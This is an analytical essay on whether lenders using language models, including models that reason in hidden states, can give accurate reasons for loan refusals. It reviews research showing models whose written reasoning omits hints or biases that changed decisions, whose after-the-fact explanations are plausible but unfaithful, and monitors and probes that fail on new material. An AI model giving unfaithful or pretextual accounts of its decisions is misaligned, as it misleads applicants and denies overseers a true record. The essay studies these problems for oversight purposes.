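Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) use this kind of evidence in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* to argue that people expect too much of algorithms because they overestimate how transparent human decisions are. People let a judge or a loan officer explain a decision by what she believed, wanted and took to be a good reason, without asking what her neurons were doing. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls this way of explaining behaviour the intentional stance. Zerilli and colleagues think an algorithm's decision should need no more than reasons of this kind, since they are enough to justify a human one.

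This is a good argument against requiring a description of a model's internal calculations. US credit law is already largely consistent with it, since lenders don't have to explain how a factor counted. The argument is weaker against requiring accurate reasons. The law requires the officer's stated reasons to be the ones she acted on, even though this can't always be checked, and that requirement still applies when people unknowingly fail to meet it.

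One reply is that a lawyer can cross-examine a person. Cross-examination is effective against a liar, who may contradict her emails or what she told a colleague. It is less effective against someone who sincerely believes a wrong account, because she can keep her oath and still be wrong about her own reasons. Most of the participants in the face experiment would have been convincing witnesses. Cross-examination can still help indirectly, by revealing that the officer approved three other people with similar employment gaps.

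Responsibility is a stronger ground for treating people differently from models. An officer who gives a reason commits herself to it, and she may lose her job if it was a pretext. A model faces no comparable consequence. A lender could have an officer vouch for the model's reasons, but if she signs whatever text the model produces without checking it, her signature doesn't make the notice any more likely to be true.

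One model's mistake can also affect far more people than one officer's. A model that wrongly refuses 1% of 200,000 applicants refuses 2,000 people, perhaps for the same hidden reason, and sends each of them the same wrong explanation. But a repeated mistake is easier to find, and the lender can spread the cost of testing the model over all 200,000 applications. These differences justify asking for more testing of a model than of a person, without requiring anyone to read the model's hidden states.

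### What a lender could record at the time

A lender can't make a model with latent reasoning leave a written trail, but it can keep the material from which somebody could later test an explanation. For the loan application, a useful record would contain:

- the statements and letter exactly as the model received them, including any text that the software misread or cut off
- the lender's instructions, and anything the model looked up
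- the exact version of the model, not just its brand name
- the settings, such as how much randomness the lender allowed and the random seed, a number that lets the same random choices be repeated
- the output, any written reasoning, and if available the probability the model gave to "approve"
- the hidden states, or enough to regenerate them
- what any human reviewer opened, and when

Hidden states take up a lot of space. A model with 60 layers and 8,000 numbers per layer for each token would produce 4.8 billion numbers for a 10,000-token file, or about 9.6 gigabytes at two bytes each. A looped model would produce more if the lender saved every pass. A lender that keeps a copy of the model can save the inputs instead and recompute the states, though small rounding differences between runs can sometimes change an answer. A lender that rents its model would need the developer to save or recompute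 the states.

Existing record-keeping rules cover part of this list. Regulation B requires a lender to keep an application, and other recorded information used to evaluate it, for 25 months after notifying a consumer of the decision. One could argue that hidden states are recorded information if the lender saves them, but the rule doesn't require the lender to save them. The EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to log events automatically and deployers to keep those logs for at least six months, but it won't require anyone to keep hidden states. Keeping everything also has a drawback for applicants, whose bank statements would be stored in another database.

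With a good record, the lender could prove which file the model processed and which version of the model was used. If the lender had also given an outside party a cryptographic fingerprint of the record on the day of the decision, it could show that nobody had altered the record since. An expert for the applicant could rerun the decision repeatedly to see how often the model declined the application, and could check the lender's stated reasons against the same system that made the decision.

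A record of the model's hidden states would date from the decision, but it wouldn't contain the reason. Any account of what the states mean is a later interpretation that could be wrong. Two experts could both reproduce the decision to decline from the same record and still disagree about whether the model had reacted to the gap in the applicant's pay or to the English in her letter.

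## Whether a model's own account shows why it decided

If the reasons in a model's written chain of thought are usually the real reasons for its decision, a switch to latent reasoning removes information the law could use. Researchers have tested for several years whether the written reasons are the real ones, and the results are mixed enough that a lender couldn't safely copy a chain of thought into an adverse action notice.

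### Planting a hint

The usual test starts with a multiple-choice question. Researchers record a model's answer, then ask the same question again with a hint that points to a different answer, such as a remark that a professor favours option C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the switch. The researchers then check whether the chain of thought acknowledges the hint:

faithfulness rate = switched answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint ÷ all answers that switched to the hinted option

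Miles Turpin and colleagues ran an early test of this in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They reordered the answer options in their prompts' worked examples so that the correct option always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked that letter for new questions, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a set of reasoning tasks. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the models' written explanations never mentioned the pattern and gave detailed arguments for the wrong answers.

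Those models reasoned in text only because the prompt told them to. Developers have since trained "reasoning models" to write long chains of thought before answering. Anthropic tested two of them in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), using six kinds of hint. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning acknowledged it about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's about 39%. Length did not indicate completeness, since chains that left out the hint tended to be longer than chains that mentioned it.

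In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters for anyone to run. The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times, and their reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's size was almost no help in predicting it.

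These figures look much better than Anthropic's, but the two studies aren't directly comparable. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 39% in Anthropic's study and 74.8% in Young's, a difference Young attributes partly to more explicit hints. Models acknowledged 79.4% of hints presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key, but only 35.5% of those presented as the model's own earlier answer.

The rate also depends on what counts as acknowledgement. For hints about a professor's opinion, a method that began with a keyword search gave a rate of 97.3%. A stricter method, in which another model judged whether the reasoning relied on the hint, gave 53.9%. Many chains evidently mentioned the professor without making clear that the professor's opinion had determined the answer. Similarly, a lender couldn't tell from a mention of the applicant's letter in a log whether the letter counted against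 her.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that these tests confuse an incomplete explanation with an unfaithful one. No short text can cover everything that happens inside a model. They replaced each chain of thought that had failed the hint test with three dots. In many of their experiments, this changed more than 20% of the answers, so the text had affected those answers even though it left out the hint. They also had models write several chains for the same question. One small model had a nearly 90% chance of mentioning the professor hint at least once in 16 attempts. Extra attempts made little difference when the hint was in the question's metadata or in a visual marker.

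This is a good defence of the chain of thought as a research tool, but it doesn't help a lender much. Regulation B requires the notice to include every principal reason, so an account that omits the decisive factor is inadequate even if everything in it is true. Running the model 16 times wouldn't solve this, because the lender would have no way of knowing which of the 16 accounts to believe.

### Loan applications with one detail changed

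*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) is the study closest to the loan case. The researchers gave seven language models 2,500 synthetic loan applications. A separate model suggested details that might affect the decisions and wrote paired versions of each application that differed in one such detail, such as the applicant's religion. The researchers looked for details that changed the approval rate by a statistically significant amount, then kept only those cited in the models' reasoning in at most 30% of the cases where the decision flipped.

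Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants with a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often than otherwise identical applicants. Its reasoning cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where changing the applicant's religion changed the decision. In one pair, the reasoning for the refusal treated the debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem, while the reasoning for the approval treated the same ratio as outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness. A lender that read only the refusal would probably have given the ratio as the reason, and nobody reading the notice would have suspected that religion affected the decision.

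The study is also relevant to the worry about the English in the applicant's letter. Google's Gemma 3 27B approved applications 4.8 percentage points more often when they suggested the applicant was proficient in English, and 4.4 points more often when the tone was formal, usually without mentioning either factor. Two other Google models showed smaller effects for English. The researchers report no effect of this kind that the other four models left unmentioned, though they may not have tested all four for it.

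The effects on loan decisions were small, between 1.5 and 6 points, and the rewritten applications may have differed in ways the researchers didn't intend. Some of the details could also be legitimate for a lender to consider. Still, the models' written reasoning left out factors that changed decisions, including some that a lender cannot lawfully use.

A log that does include such a factor can be hard to interpret. Grok 4.1 Fast referred to applicants' demographics far more often than the other models did, sometimes calling them "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting". The demographics might have had no effect on its decisions, but the lender would have to test the model to find out.

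### Whether a loan decision needs written reasoning

For harder tasks, there is strong evidence that a model's written reasoning does reflect how it reached its answer. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), researchers at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gave models mathematics problems they couldn't solve unaided, along with clues to the answers. Some clues stated the answer. Others took several steps to work out, and the researchers checked which ones a model could use without writing anything down. In 21,272 runs with clues too complex for that, they found only three in which the reasoning plausibly neither showed the steps nor mentioned the clue. The models often didn't mention simple clues. The limit on what a model can compute in a single pass would explain the difference, because only the complex clues require it to write anything down.

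*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) found a similar difference by interrupting models partway through their reasoning and making them answer at once. On fairly easy questions that mostly required recall, DeepSeek-R1's early answers usually matched its final ones well before the text revealed the answer. The paper calls the remaining text performative. On graduate-level science questions, the early answers were poor at first and improved about as fast as the text revealed the answer. OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS 120B showed the same pattern less clearly.

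Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, used hidden states to estimate when each of nine models had settled on its answer, and compared this step by step with when the answer appeared in the text. The two agreed on 61.9% of steps. In 58% of the mismatches, the model had already settled on its answer but kept writing. Replacing the text of such steps had almost no effect on accuracy, which suggests that much of it was padding.

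One of their results seems to contradict the other two studies. The agreement was weaker on tasks where written reasoning improved accuracy the most (a correlation of −0.42). Much of that correlation comes from a single set of planning problems, and a rank-based version wasn't statistically significant. The studies also measure different things. A chain of thought can contain steps the model needed and still state the answer after the model has reached it.

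A routine loan decision probably resembles the easy questions. A strong model may need to write out its work to add up six months of deposits from messy statements, and that text would be a fairly good guide to what it added. But it could react badly to an informal letter without writing anything down. The log is therefore likely to be most reliable about the figures and least reliable about the judgment that follows, where an unlawful factor would most easily enter.

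### Asking the model afterwards

If the log contains no reason, the lender can ask the model why it declined the application. The model receives the file, the decision and the question as a single input and generates a likely continuation. It has no record of how it reached the decision other than the text the lender supplies, so it can't look up the reason.

When the same model processes a loan file again to explain a refusal, it may repeat some of the calculations that led to the refusal, and these could influence its explanation. But the model has also learned from many human explanations of why lenders refuse loans, so it would be likely to answer "insufficient income" whatever the actual reason for the refusal.

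Barez and colleagues describe a small example from research that looked inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. The model combined an exact calculation with memorised patterns for adding numbers of roughly that size. When researchers asked how it had got the answer, it described the school method of adding the digits and carrying the one. This explanation was plausible but at least partly wrong, much like those that shoppers gave Nisbett and Wilson for their choice of stockings.

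The position paper *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) calls models' explanations of their own answers "highly plausible, questionably faithful". It points out that a model produces its explanation by the same process as its answer, without access to information about that process. The explanation can also vary from one run to the next. Asking for an explanation together with the decision doesn't solve the problem, because the request may change the decision.

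They still see uses for self-explanations. A model could translate a technical explanation into plain language, or set out arguments for a human decision-maker to weigh. This suggests that a lender could let the model draft the notice but not choose the reasons. Someone would first have to establish the reasons another way, then check that the model hadn't added any others.

*Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues, 2025) tested self-explanations on loan data. Four small open models predicted whether borrowers would repay, and the researchers used a feature attribution method to measure whether each of 12 numerical factors raised the prediction, lowered it or did neither. They also asked each model which effect each factor would have. The models' answers matched the measurements for between 3 and 8 of the 12 factors, while guessing would match about 4. Mistral-7B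 went from 3 matches to 7 when the researchers also asked it for a brief explanation.

These models are far weaker than the ones a lender would use today. The researchers also asked about each factor in general, so the study did not test explanations of particular refusals. But a lender might well ask a model the same general question when writing its list of standard reasons, and the study shows why the lender should check the answers. The researchers suspect that the models responded to the names of the factors, for instance by treating anything called "profit" as helpful.

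#### Different explanations for different people

A model that invents its explanations might give some people better ones than others. In *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models*, Veldanda (2026) tested five models on 80 scenarios, 20 of them about credit. The versions of each scenario differed only in the person's demographic details, such as a name. Each prompt stated the decision, and the model only had to justify it. Veldanda reports significant differences in the explanations on all eight measures, including length, tone and reading level.

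That result means little by itself, because the test was whether the absolute difference between two explanations was greater than zero, and almost any change of wording produces such a difference. Comparing explanations for two names from the same group would have shown how much they vary even when the group stays the same.

The results that take direction into account are more useful but mixed. Explanations for women were on average 17 words longer than those for men. Muslims got about one and a half fewer distinct reasons than Christians, but that result comes from only eight scenarios. Explanations did not differ significantly by race in length, tone, reading level or number of reasons. If a lender's notices gave one group fewer or less detailed reasons, that could be a separate legal problem, because the Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids discrimination in any aspect of a credit transaction.

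More relevant to the loan case, Veldanda also told each model that the decision had gone the other way on the same facts and asked it to justify that outcome. The models nearly always produced a justification. A model's explanation of the actual decision may still be accurate, but a lender that tells a model "you declined this application, explain why" will get reasons for declining whether or not they had anything to do with the decision.

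### What the lender actually receives

Researchers who study written reasoning need access to the full text, and a lender may not have it. A lender that runs an open-weight model on its own computers can keep every word. One that rents a model usually gets less:

- OpenAI has withheld the raw chain of thought from customers since its first reasoning model in 2024. By 2025 a developer could request a summary, and otherwise received only the answer.
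- Google gave developers summaries of the reasoning in its Gemini models.
- Anthropic returned the full text for Claude 3.7 Sonnet but switched to summaries with Claude 4 in May 2025, with fuller access by arrangement.
- DeepSeek's own service returned the full text.

These terms vary between models, so a lender should check them before signing a contract. OpenAI and Anthropic have also supplied reasoning in encrypted form, which a customer can send back to the model in a later request but can't read. A lender could therefore store the reasoning behind a refusal for 25 months without being able to read it.

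Developers have a commercial motive for withholding the full text, since a competitor could train its own model on it. For the lender, a summary adds another source of error. If a second model writes the summary, the lender has one model's paraphrase of another model's incomplete account. A lender that gets only the answer is even worse off. By Young's rough keyword count, the hint appeared in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS 120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young describes this as suppression, though an answer to a multiple-choice question can be so short that it leaves out nearly everything.

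An applicant who sues might be able to get the full text from the developer, if the developer still has it. But the lender must send its notice within 30 days, usually long before anybody sues.

### How much of the problem is new

Most of the lender's difficulty in the loan case would exist even if the model wrote out its reasoning. The applicant's English could still influence the decision without being mentioned in that reasoning. If the lender asked why the model had declined the application, the model would still generate a new explanation, and the lender might never see the original text. With either kind of model, the lender would have to check the stated reasons against something other than the model's own account.

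Latent reasoning removes a useful kind of evidence, a written log that can reveal unlawful reasons. A chain of thought that gives only lawful reasons doesn't prove that the model used no others, but one that states "the applicant's English is poor, so she may struggle to keep this job" would be strong evidence for her in court. Such passages might not be rare, since the reasoning in Young's tests mentioned the hint about seven times in ten. A log can also reveal a plain mistake, such as a misread deposit, and help investigators decide what to test.

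Applicants and regulators therefore have more to lose from unwritten reasoning than lenders do, since a lender with no log has no damaging record to disclose. How much applicants and regulators lose depends on the task. If a model couldn't reason in hidden states, it would have to write down much of its work to investigate suspected fraud across thousands of transactions, and that text would probably be informative. It might write little of use if it only had to read a letter and six bank statements.

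## Whether hidden reasoning can be read back

A lender that can't rely on the model's log or its later answers could examine the model's hidden states. These are unlabeled numbers, so in the loan case an engineer would have to find out which patterns represent the gap in pay, the lower salary and the letter's English, and then which of those patterns affected the decision.

### Four ways to examine a hidden state

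The simplest method is vocabulary projection, often called the logit lens. To choose a token, a language model multiplies its last hidden state by a table of numbers with one row for each token in its vocabulary, then converts the resulting scores into probabilities. An engineer can apply the same step to a hidden state from the middle of the computation. Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, write it as

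*p*(token | *z*) = softmax(*W* · LN(*z*) + *b*)

Here *z* is the hidden state, LN rescales it, *W* is the table, *b* is a fixed adjustment, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If the most probable tokens were "gap", "unemployed" and "unstable", the engineer would have a clue to what the model was computing when it declined the loan.

A probe is a small classifier that detects one concept in hidden states. The engineer collects states from many applications, labels each application by whether it has the concept, and trains the classifier to tell the two groups apart. In the loan case, the most useful label would be whether the letter's English changed the decision. But the engineer can only learn that by running each application twice, once with the letter as written and once with a polished version. A probe therefore can't replace these tests, though it can extend their results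 to untested applications.

An engineer can also train a second model to translate hidden states into sentences. This requires examples of states paired with the right text. SIM-CoT, a continuous-thought design, uses written solutions to the training problems, and the second model learns to reproduce each written step from the corresponding hidden state. The output is the easiest to read, but the second model can write fluent sentences that don't match the state.

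Finally, the engineer can alter a hidden state while the model is running and see whether the decision changes. The engineer might delete or strengthen a pattern in that state, or replace it with a pattern from another application.

Only altering the state tests what caused the decision. The other methods show what information a state contains, and a model's states contain a lot of information it doesn't use. A probe might detect an applicant's age in the hidden states for most applications, since bank statements hint at it, even if age never affected a decision. If deleting the age pattern changed "decline" to "approve", that would be evidence that age affected the decision.

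This test can also go wrong. The altered state may be one the model would never reach by itself, so its behaviour afterwards may be weak evidence of how it normally makes decisions. Even if the decision stays the same, the deleted pattern may have contributed to it, because models often have more than one way to reach the same answer.

### Anthropic's work on unspoken concepts

In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic published an improved form of vocabulary projection in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* and used alterations to check its results. They mostly studied Claude Sonnet 4.5. Like any language model, it does computation within each pass that isn't written out as text, though it isn't a continuous-thought model.

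Vocabulary projection works poorly in a model's earlier layers, which encode information differently from the last one. For each layer, the team measured how a small change in the hidden state affects the last layer's states at that word and all later words, and averaged the results over 1,000 texts. This gave a matrix, *J*, that converts a state *h* from that layer into the last layer's format before the projection:

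lens(*h*) = softmax(*W* · norm(*J h*))

The team named the method the Jacobian lens because such a matrix is called a Jacobian. If *J* leaves the state unchanged, the formula reduces to ordinary vocabulary projection. The output is a ranked list of words that the state makes the model more likely to produce, immediately or later.

In one test, Claude had to complete the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", Claude's answer changed from 8 to 6. They repeated this on 50 questions with an unstated middle step. The answer changed to fit the new concept in 70% of trials on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% on the smaller Haiku 4.5.

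This is good evidence that the lens can find steps a model uses. The same paper also shows that a readout can mislead, because a concept can appear in it without affecting the task. Claude read short Spanish passages and either named a famous author who wrote in the passage's language or continued the text. "Spanish" appeared in the readout for both tasks. Swapping it for "French" changed the author from García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but Claude still continued the passage in Spanish.

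The lens can also miss information the model is using. When Claude continued a text with lines of a fixed width, it broke the lines in about the right places, so it must have kept track of their length. But no numbers appeared in the readout, and altering the patterns for numbers didn't move the line breaks. When the researchers asked Claude how long a line was, the numbers appeared, and altering them changed the answer.

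The patterns that the lens detects account for at most about 10% of the variation in Claude's hidden states. When the researchers suppressed the strongest of these patterns across a range of middle layers, Claude became much worse at questions with several steps, but it did nearly as well as before on multiple-choice questions and on judging whether a text was positive or negative. This should worry a lender, because a model's reaction to clumsy English in a letter may be more like judging a text's tone than like answering a question with several steps. If so, the lens might not show it.

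The lens also can identify only concepts that fit in a single token, and it lists words without showing how they relate. A readout of "gap", "salary" and "decline" doesn't explain whether "gap" or "salary" led to "decline". Some readouts made no sense to the researchers. They recommend the lens as one auditing tool among several and don't claim that it would reveal every plan a model might carry out.

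Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports that these patterns emerged during training without being designed. A lender therefore can't assume that another company's model has them, especially if its developer trained it to reason in hidden states.

### Readable steps in models that reason in hidden states

Chang and colleagues are the most optimistic about continuous-thought models. They trained three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters to reason in six hidden states before answering. They used two methods, Coconut and CODI. CODI teaches a model to compress written reasoning into hidden states. A simple linear formula could convert the hidden states into close matches for those of a model that wrote out its steps. Vocabulary projection gave the right token 38% of the time, far better than chance. The team concluded that the hidden states are faithful, compressed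 versions of the reasoning.

The researchers' own tests of altering the hidden reasoning support a weaker conclusion. Deleting all of it changed only 10.7% of answers. Small edits to an early state changed 21.5% or 24.1%, depending on the method, but the researchers had aimed those edits at the right answer. This shows that an engineer can steer a model through its hidden states, but not that the states held the reason for its original answer. Transplanting one problem's hidden reasoning into another changed 2.5% of answers, compared with 95% for written reasoning. The team also used its findings to adjust the models as they ran, which produced consistent but small accuracy gains of 0.4 to 1.8 percentage points.

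*Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues, 2026) added the control models that Chang and colleagues lacked. It tested GPT-2 small, a much older and smaller model, on arithmetic problems and puzzles that involve following a chain of links between categories. Earlier researchers had found that Coconut's hidden states seemed to hold several possible paths through such a puzzle and then narrow them to the right one, and they took this as evidence of a search.

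One control model went through the same training stages as Coconut but used fixed placeholder tokens where Coconut feeds its hidden states back in. It showed the same narrowing pattern, so the pattern can't be evidence that the feedback performs a search. The pattern reversed when the researchers kept the feedback but mixed up the order of the training stages. In arithmetic, correct intermediate numbers could be read from the placeholder model's states more often overall than from CODI's.

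The team then removed the hidden reasoning to see how much each model needed it. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Model | Puzzles | Puzzles, reasoning removed | Arithmetic | Arithmetic, reasoning removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coconut | 98.0 | 97.8 | 35.7 | 7.7 |
| CODI | 80.0 | 80.0 | 41.8 | 25.6 |
| Placeholder tokens | 95.4 | 95.6 | 26.4 | 21.4 |
| Coconut, training stages mixed | 96.0 | 91.8 | 30.8 | 39.1 |

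On the puzzles, Coconut's hidden states contained what looked like an orderly search, but deleting them made almost no difference. A lender could mistakenly read a neat sequence of reasons from states that the model didn't need. Coconut clearly did need its hidden states for arithmetic. The last row is odd because removing the hidden reasoning improved the model's arithmetic.

When Aswal and colleagues greatly amplified the most sensitive parts of the puzzle states, some of Coconut's answers changed, so they don't conclude that the states were irrelevant. They think the states' influence is a matter of degree, and that researchers should measure it before trying to interpret a pattern.

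#### Do the two papers contradict each other?

The two papers disagree mainly about what a readable pattern proves. Chang and colleagues show that the hidden states contain information about the reasoning steps. Without control models, they can't tell whether the model reasons with this information or whether training on written solutions leaves such traces anyway. Aswal and colleagues show that such traces can appear without the proposed mechanism.

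The difference in models could still matter. Removing Coconut's hidden reasoning lowered GPT-2 small's arithmetic accuracy by 28 percentage points, so it must have changed at least 28% of the answers. The corresponding figure in the more optimistic paper was 10.7%. Perhaps larger models can compute more in a single pass and depend less on the extra steps. Testing this would require running the same controls on the larger models.

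#### Predicting whether a hint changed the answer

In *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026) compared models that reason in text with models that reason in hidden states. They used four versions of a Llama model with one billion parameters. One answered immediately, one wrote out its steps, and two reasoned in hidden states, using CODI and SIM-CoT. They planted hints, much as in the tests of written reasoning, and trained all four versions to exploit them to varying degrees. A monitor then had to judge from a single run whether the hint had changed the answer. They scored the monitor by AUC, a measure also used for credit models, where guessing scores 0.5.

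On mathematics problems, the written steps often revealed that the hint had changed the answer. The answer contradicted the last step of the calculation in 79% of these cases, compared with 4% of other cases. On common-sense questions, the researchers instead counted answers that the reasoning never mentioned, and the figures were 26% and 7%. Many lines of reasoning can support an answer to such a question, so the model can write a plausible case for whatever the hint suggested. A loan file with both good and bad points is probably more like a common-sense question than a mathematics problem.

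The best monitor for most models and tasks was a probe that read the hidden states at the point where the model gave its answer. But it wasn't always as accurate on new material. On a different set of mathematics problems, the probes still scored between 0.85 and 0.91. On new common-sense questions, the score for CODI fell by 0.17, to 0.74, and the score for SIM-CoT fell by 0.25, to 0.53, barely better than guessing. The score for the version that wrote out its steps fell by only 0.05. A lender that trained a probe on personal loans and then used it on car loans might get confident results that were close to random.

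SIM-CoT's translator did badly too. On the common-sense questions, it turned every hidden state into a variation of a phrase beginning with "People". On mathematics, it often produced numbers from the right calculation, but they were noisy and didn't help the monitor.

Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the type of task and the monitor's access to the model's internals mattered more than whether the model reasoned in text. That's more encouraging for a developer, which has full access, than for a lender that rents its model. They tested only one small base model and had to train it to rely on hints.

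#### DiffusionGemma

Engels and colleagues got a clearer result on DiffusionGemma, partly because its design keeps the information it passes between revisions close to ordinary words. Each vector it passes is a weighted mixture of the model's numerical codes for tokens. The researchers used vocabulary projection to restrict this information to a few likely tokens at each position. The model matched its normal scores on coding, mathematics and science tests when they kept only the top eight tokens, and also when they kept only those to which it gave a probability of at least 3%.

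This tested cause as well as providing a readout, because it showed that the model still worked without the part the team had discarded. On 800 requests from real users, the more probable tokens were mostly guesses at the final word or at nearby words. Many of the other tokens in the top eight were hard to interpret, because once one word has nearly all the probability, the remaining seven are fairly arbitrary.

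Even so, readable snapshots don't fully explain how the model gets from one to the next. Later words in a block can influence earlier ones, and the researchers found examples of DiffusionGemma reasoning out of order. A lender's model that worked this way might settle on "decline" at the end of a block before filling in the reasons above it.

None of these studies tested a looped model, the design OpenAI reportedly used in part of GPT-6 Astra. They also mostly used questions with a known right answer. A loan decision has no such answer, which makes it harder to check whether an engineer has correctly identified the steps that led to it.

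### Could a lender cite a reason found this way?

US credit law requires reasons that accurately describe the factors "actually considered or scored". A readout alone shouldn't be enough to meet this requirement, because a lender couldn't tell from it whether a concept affected the decision or was only present. In the Spanish example, the concept was present in both tasks but affected only one.

A lender would have a much better case if altering the pattern changed the decision, but it would still need to connect the pattern to the file. Suppose the lens shows "unstable" and deleting that pattern turns the refusal into an approval. "Unstable" isn't in the applicant's record. The model could have got it from the gap in pay, the remark about a probation period, or the way she wrote her letter. The engineer could remove each from the file in turn and see whether "unstable" disappears. If it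 disappears only when the gap is removed, and the decision also changes, "gap in employment" seems a fair description of a factor the model considered.

It might not be the only principal reason, though. If deleting the pattern for poor English doesn't change the decision, the model may have represented her English in another pattern, or in a form the lens can't detect.

A lender might also prefer not to use these methods, because an accurate notice that gave the applicant's English as a reason could become evidence of discrimination against her. The methods may therefore be more useful to an investigator or an applicant's expert than to the person drafting the notice.

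In Europe, the Court of Justice requires a concise and intelligible explanation. A list of words from a hidden state wouldn't meet that requirement, but an engineer's findings could support an explanation that does. The engineer might find, for instance, that the model treated the gap as a sign of unstable employment and that this changed the result. That finding comes closer to describing the "procedure actually applied" than a list of factors does.

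### How often may the method be wrong?

Neither Regulation B nor the GDPR sets an acceptable error rate for explanations. But a lender that knows its method produces the wrong reason in one in ten notices could hardly rely on Regulation B's excuse for inadvertent errors.

In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the US Supreme Court told federal judges to consider a method's known or potential error rate when deciding whether to admit expert evidence. Judges should also consider whether researchers have tested the method, peer-reviewed it and generally accept it. The Court didn't set a maximum error rate. An expert who had altered a model's hidden states and repeated the result many times could probably give a judge an error rate, but an expert relying on a translator's sentence might not have one for loan decisions.

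The published figures can't be read directly as error rates for notices. The 70% success rate for swaps in Claude doesn't mean that 30% of the readouts were wrong, because a failed swap doesn't show whether the readout was right. An AUC doesn't give an error rate either, because the number of mistakes depends on the lender's threshold and on how common the factor is.

Suppose a lender refuses 10,000 people, and the applicant's English was decisive for 200 of them. A probe flags 85% of those 200 and wrongly flags 10% of the other 9,800. That makes 170 correct flags and 980 wrong ones, so only about 15% of the flags are right. The lender could not reasonably tell all 1,150 people that their English was the reason. But it could rerun their applications with rewritten letters, which would take much less work than rerunning all 10,000, although it would miss the 30 people the probe failed to flag.

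A regulator would probably accept a fairly inaccurate probe for choosing which cases to test, but expect much more accuracy from the method that produces the reasons in the notice. The regulator could reasonably ask the lender to show that this method recovers the right reason in cases where the lender already knows it. For example, the lender could train a copy of the model to refuse people for a chosen reason, then check whether its engineers can find that reason without being told. This would be good evidence, though a planted reason may be easier to find than one the model learned by itself.

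### Who has access to the hidden states

A lender that runs an open-weight model on its own computers can use all these methods if it has the engineers. The Jacobian lens takes fairly little computation. Someone has to compute the matrices once for each model, and each readout then takes one matrix multiplication per layer. Gurnee and colleagues point out that readouts for some open models are already available on Neuronpedia, a public website for examining language models. Alterations take more computation because the model has to redo the rest of its processing after each one.

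A lender that rents its model usually can't see the hidden states, so it can't use any of these methods itself. It also can't examine an open model instead and use the results in its notices, because a model that makes nearly the same decisions may rely on different factors.

The developer could run the tests for the lender, or offer a tool that returns the results without revealing the hidden states. Before using the model, the lender would have to agree to one of these arrangements in a contract that covers how long the developer keeps the exact version of the model, whether it will alter hidden states on request, how quickly it will respond, and what it will show a regulator. A promise of reasonable cooperation wouldn't be much use, because the lender has only 30 days to send a notice.

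An employer often rents its recruitment tool from a vendor, which in turn rents the language model from a developer. The vendor has the CVs, the instructions and the scores, but only the developer has the model's hidden states. A rejected applicant who sued might have to seek evidence from all three companies, and the developer might have deleted the model by then.

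## Whether testing inputs and outputs finds the reasons

A lender that can't see a model's hidden states can still change an application, run it again and see whether the decision changes. This test uses only inputs and outputs, so it works the same way whether the model reasons in text or in hidden states. Lenders have used it for years to explain decision-tree models, so there is a fair amount of evidence on how well it works, though most of it comes from applications whose data fits in a table.

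These tests only show what the system decides for each set of facts. To get a reason from them, someone has to choose which facts to change, what to change them to, and how to summarize the results in a few words for the applicant. Two careful lenders could make different choices and send different notices about the same refusal.

### Dividing up a refusal with Shapley values

Many feature attribution tools use Shapley values. The name comes from the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, who worked out in the early 1950s how to divide a team's winnings among its members. In lending, the team consists of the factors in an application, and the lender divides up the difference between the applicant's result and that of a reference applicant it would approve. It starts with the reference applicant, switches the factors to the applicant's values one at a time, and notes how much the result moves at each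 switch. A factor's effect can depend on which factors came before it, so the lender averages over every possible order:

*φᵢ* = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

Here *n* is the number of factors, and the sum runs over every group *S* that leaves out factor *i*. *v*(*S*) is the result when the factors in *S* have the applicant's values and the rest have the reference applicant's. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the factors in *S* come before factor *i*. The values for all the factors add up to the difference between the two applicants' results.

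Suppose a system declines anyone who has been in their job only a short time, and also anyone with both high debt and a missed payment. An applicant has all three factors, and the reference applicant has none. There are six orders in which to switch the factors. Time in job triggers the refusal in the four where it comes first or second, since neither debt nor a missed payment is enough alone. In the two where it comes last, debt and the missed payment have already caused a refusal, and whichever of them came second gets the credit. Time in job therefore gets 2/3 of the credit, and the other two factors get 1/6 each.

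A lender that gave only the top reason would write "length of employment", which is true. But if the applicant stays in her job for two more years and applies again, the lender will still decline her because of the debt and the missed payment, unless one of those has changed too. A test that changed one factor at a time would have been even less informative, because no single change gets her approved.

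The shares also depend on the reference applicant. If the lender compared her with someone it approved despite a missed payment, time in job and debt would get 1/2 each, and the missed payment would get nothing because both applicants have one. That would make a better notice, since changing both named factors gets her approved.

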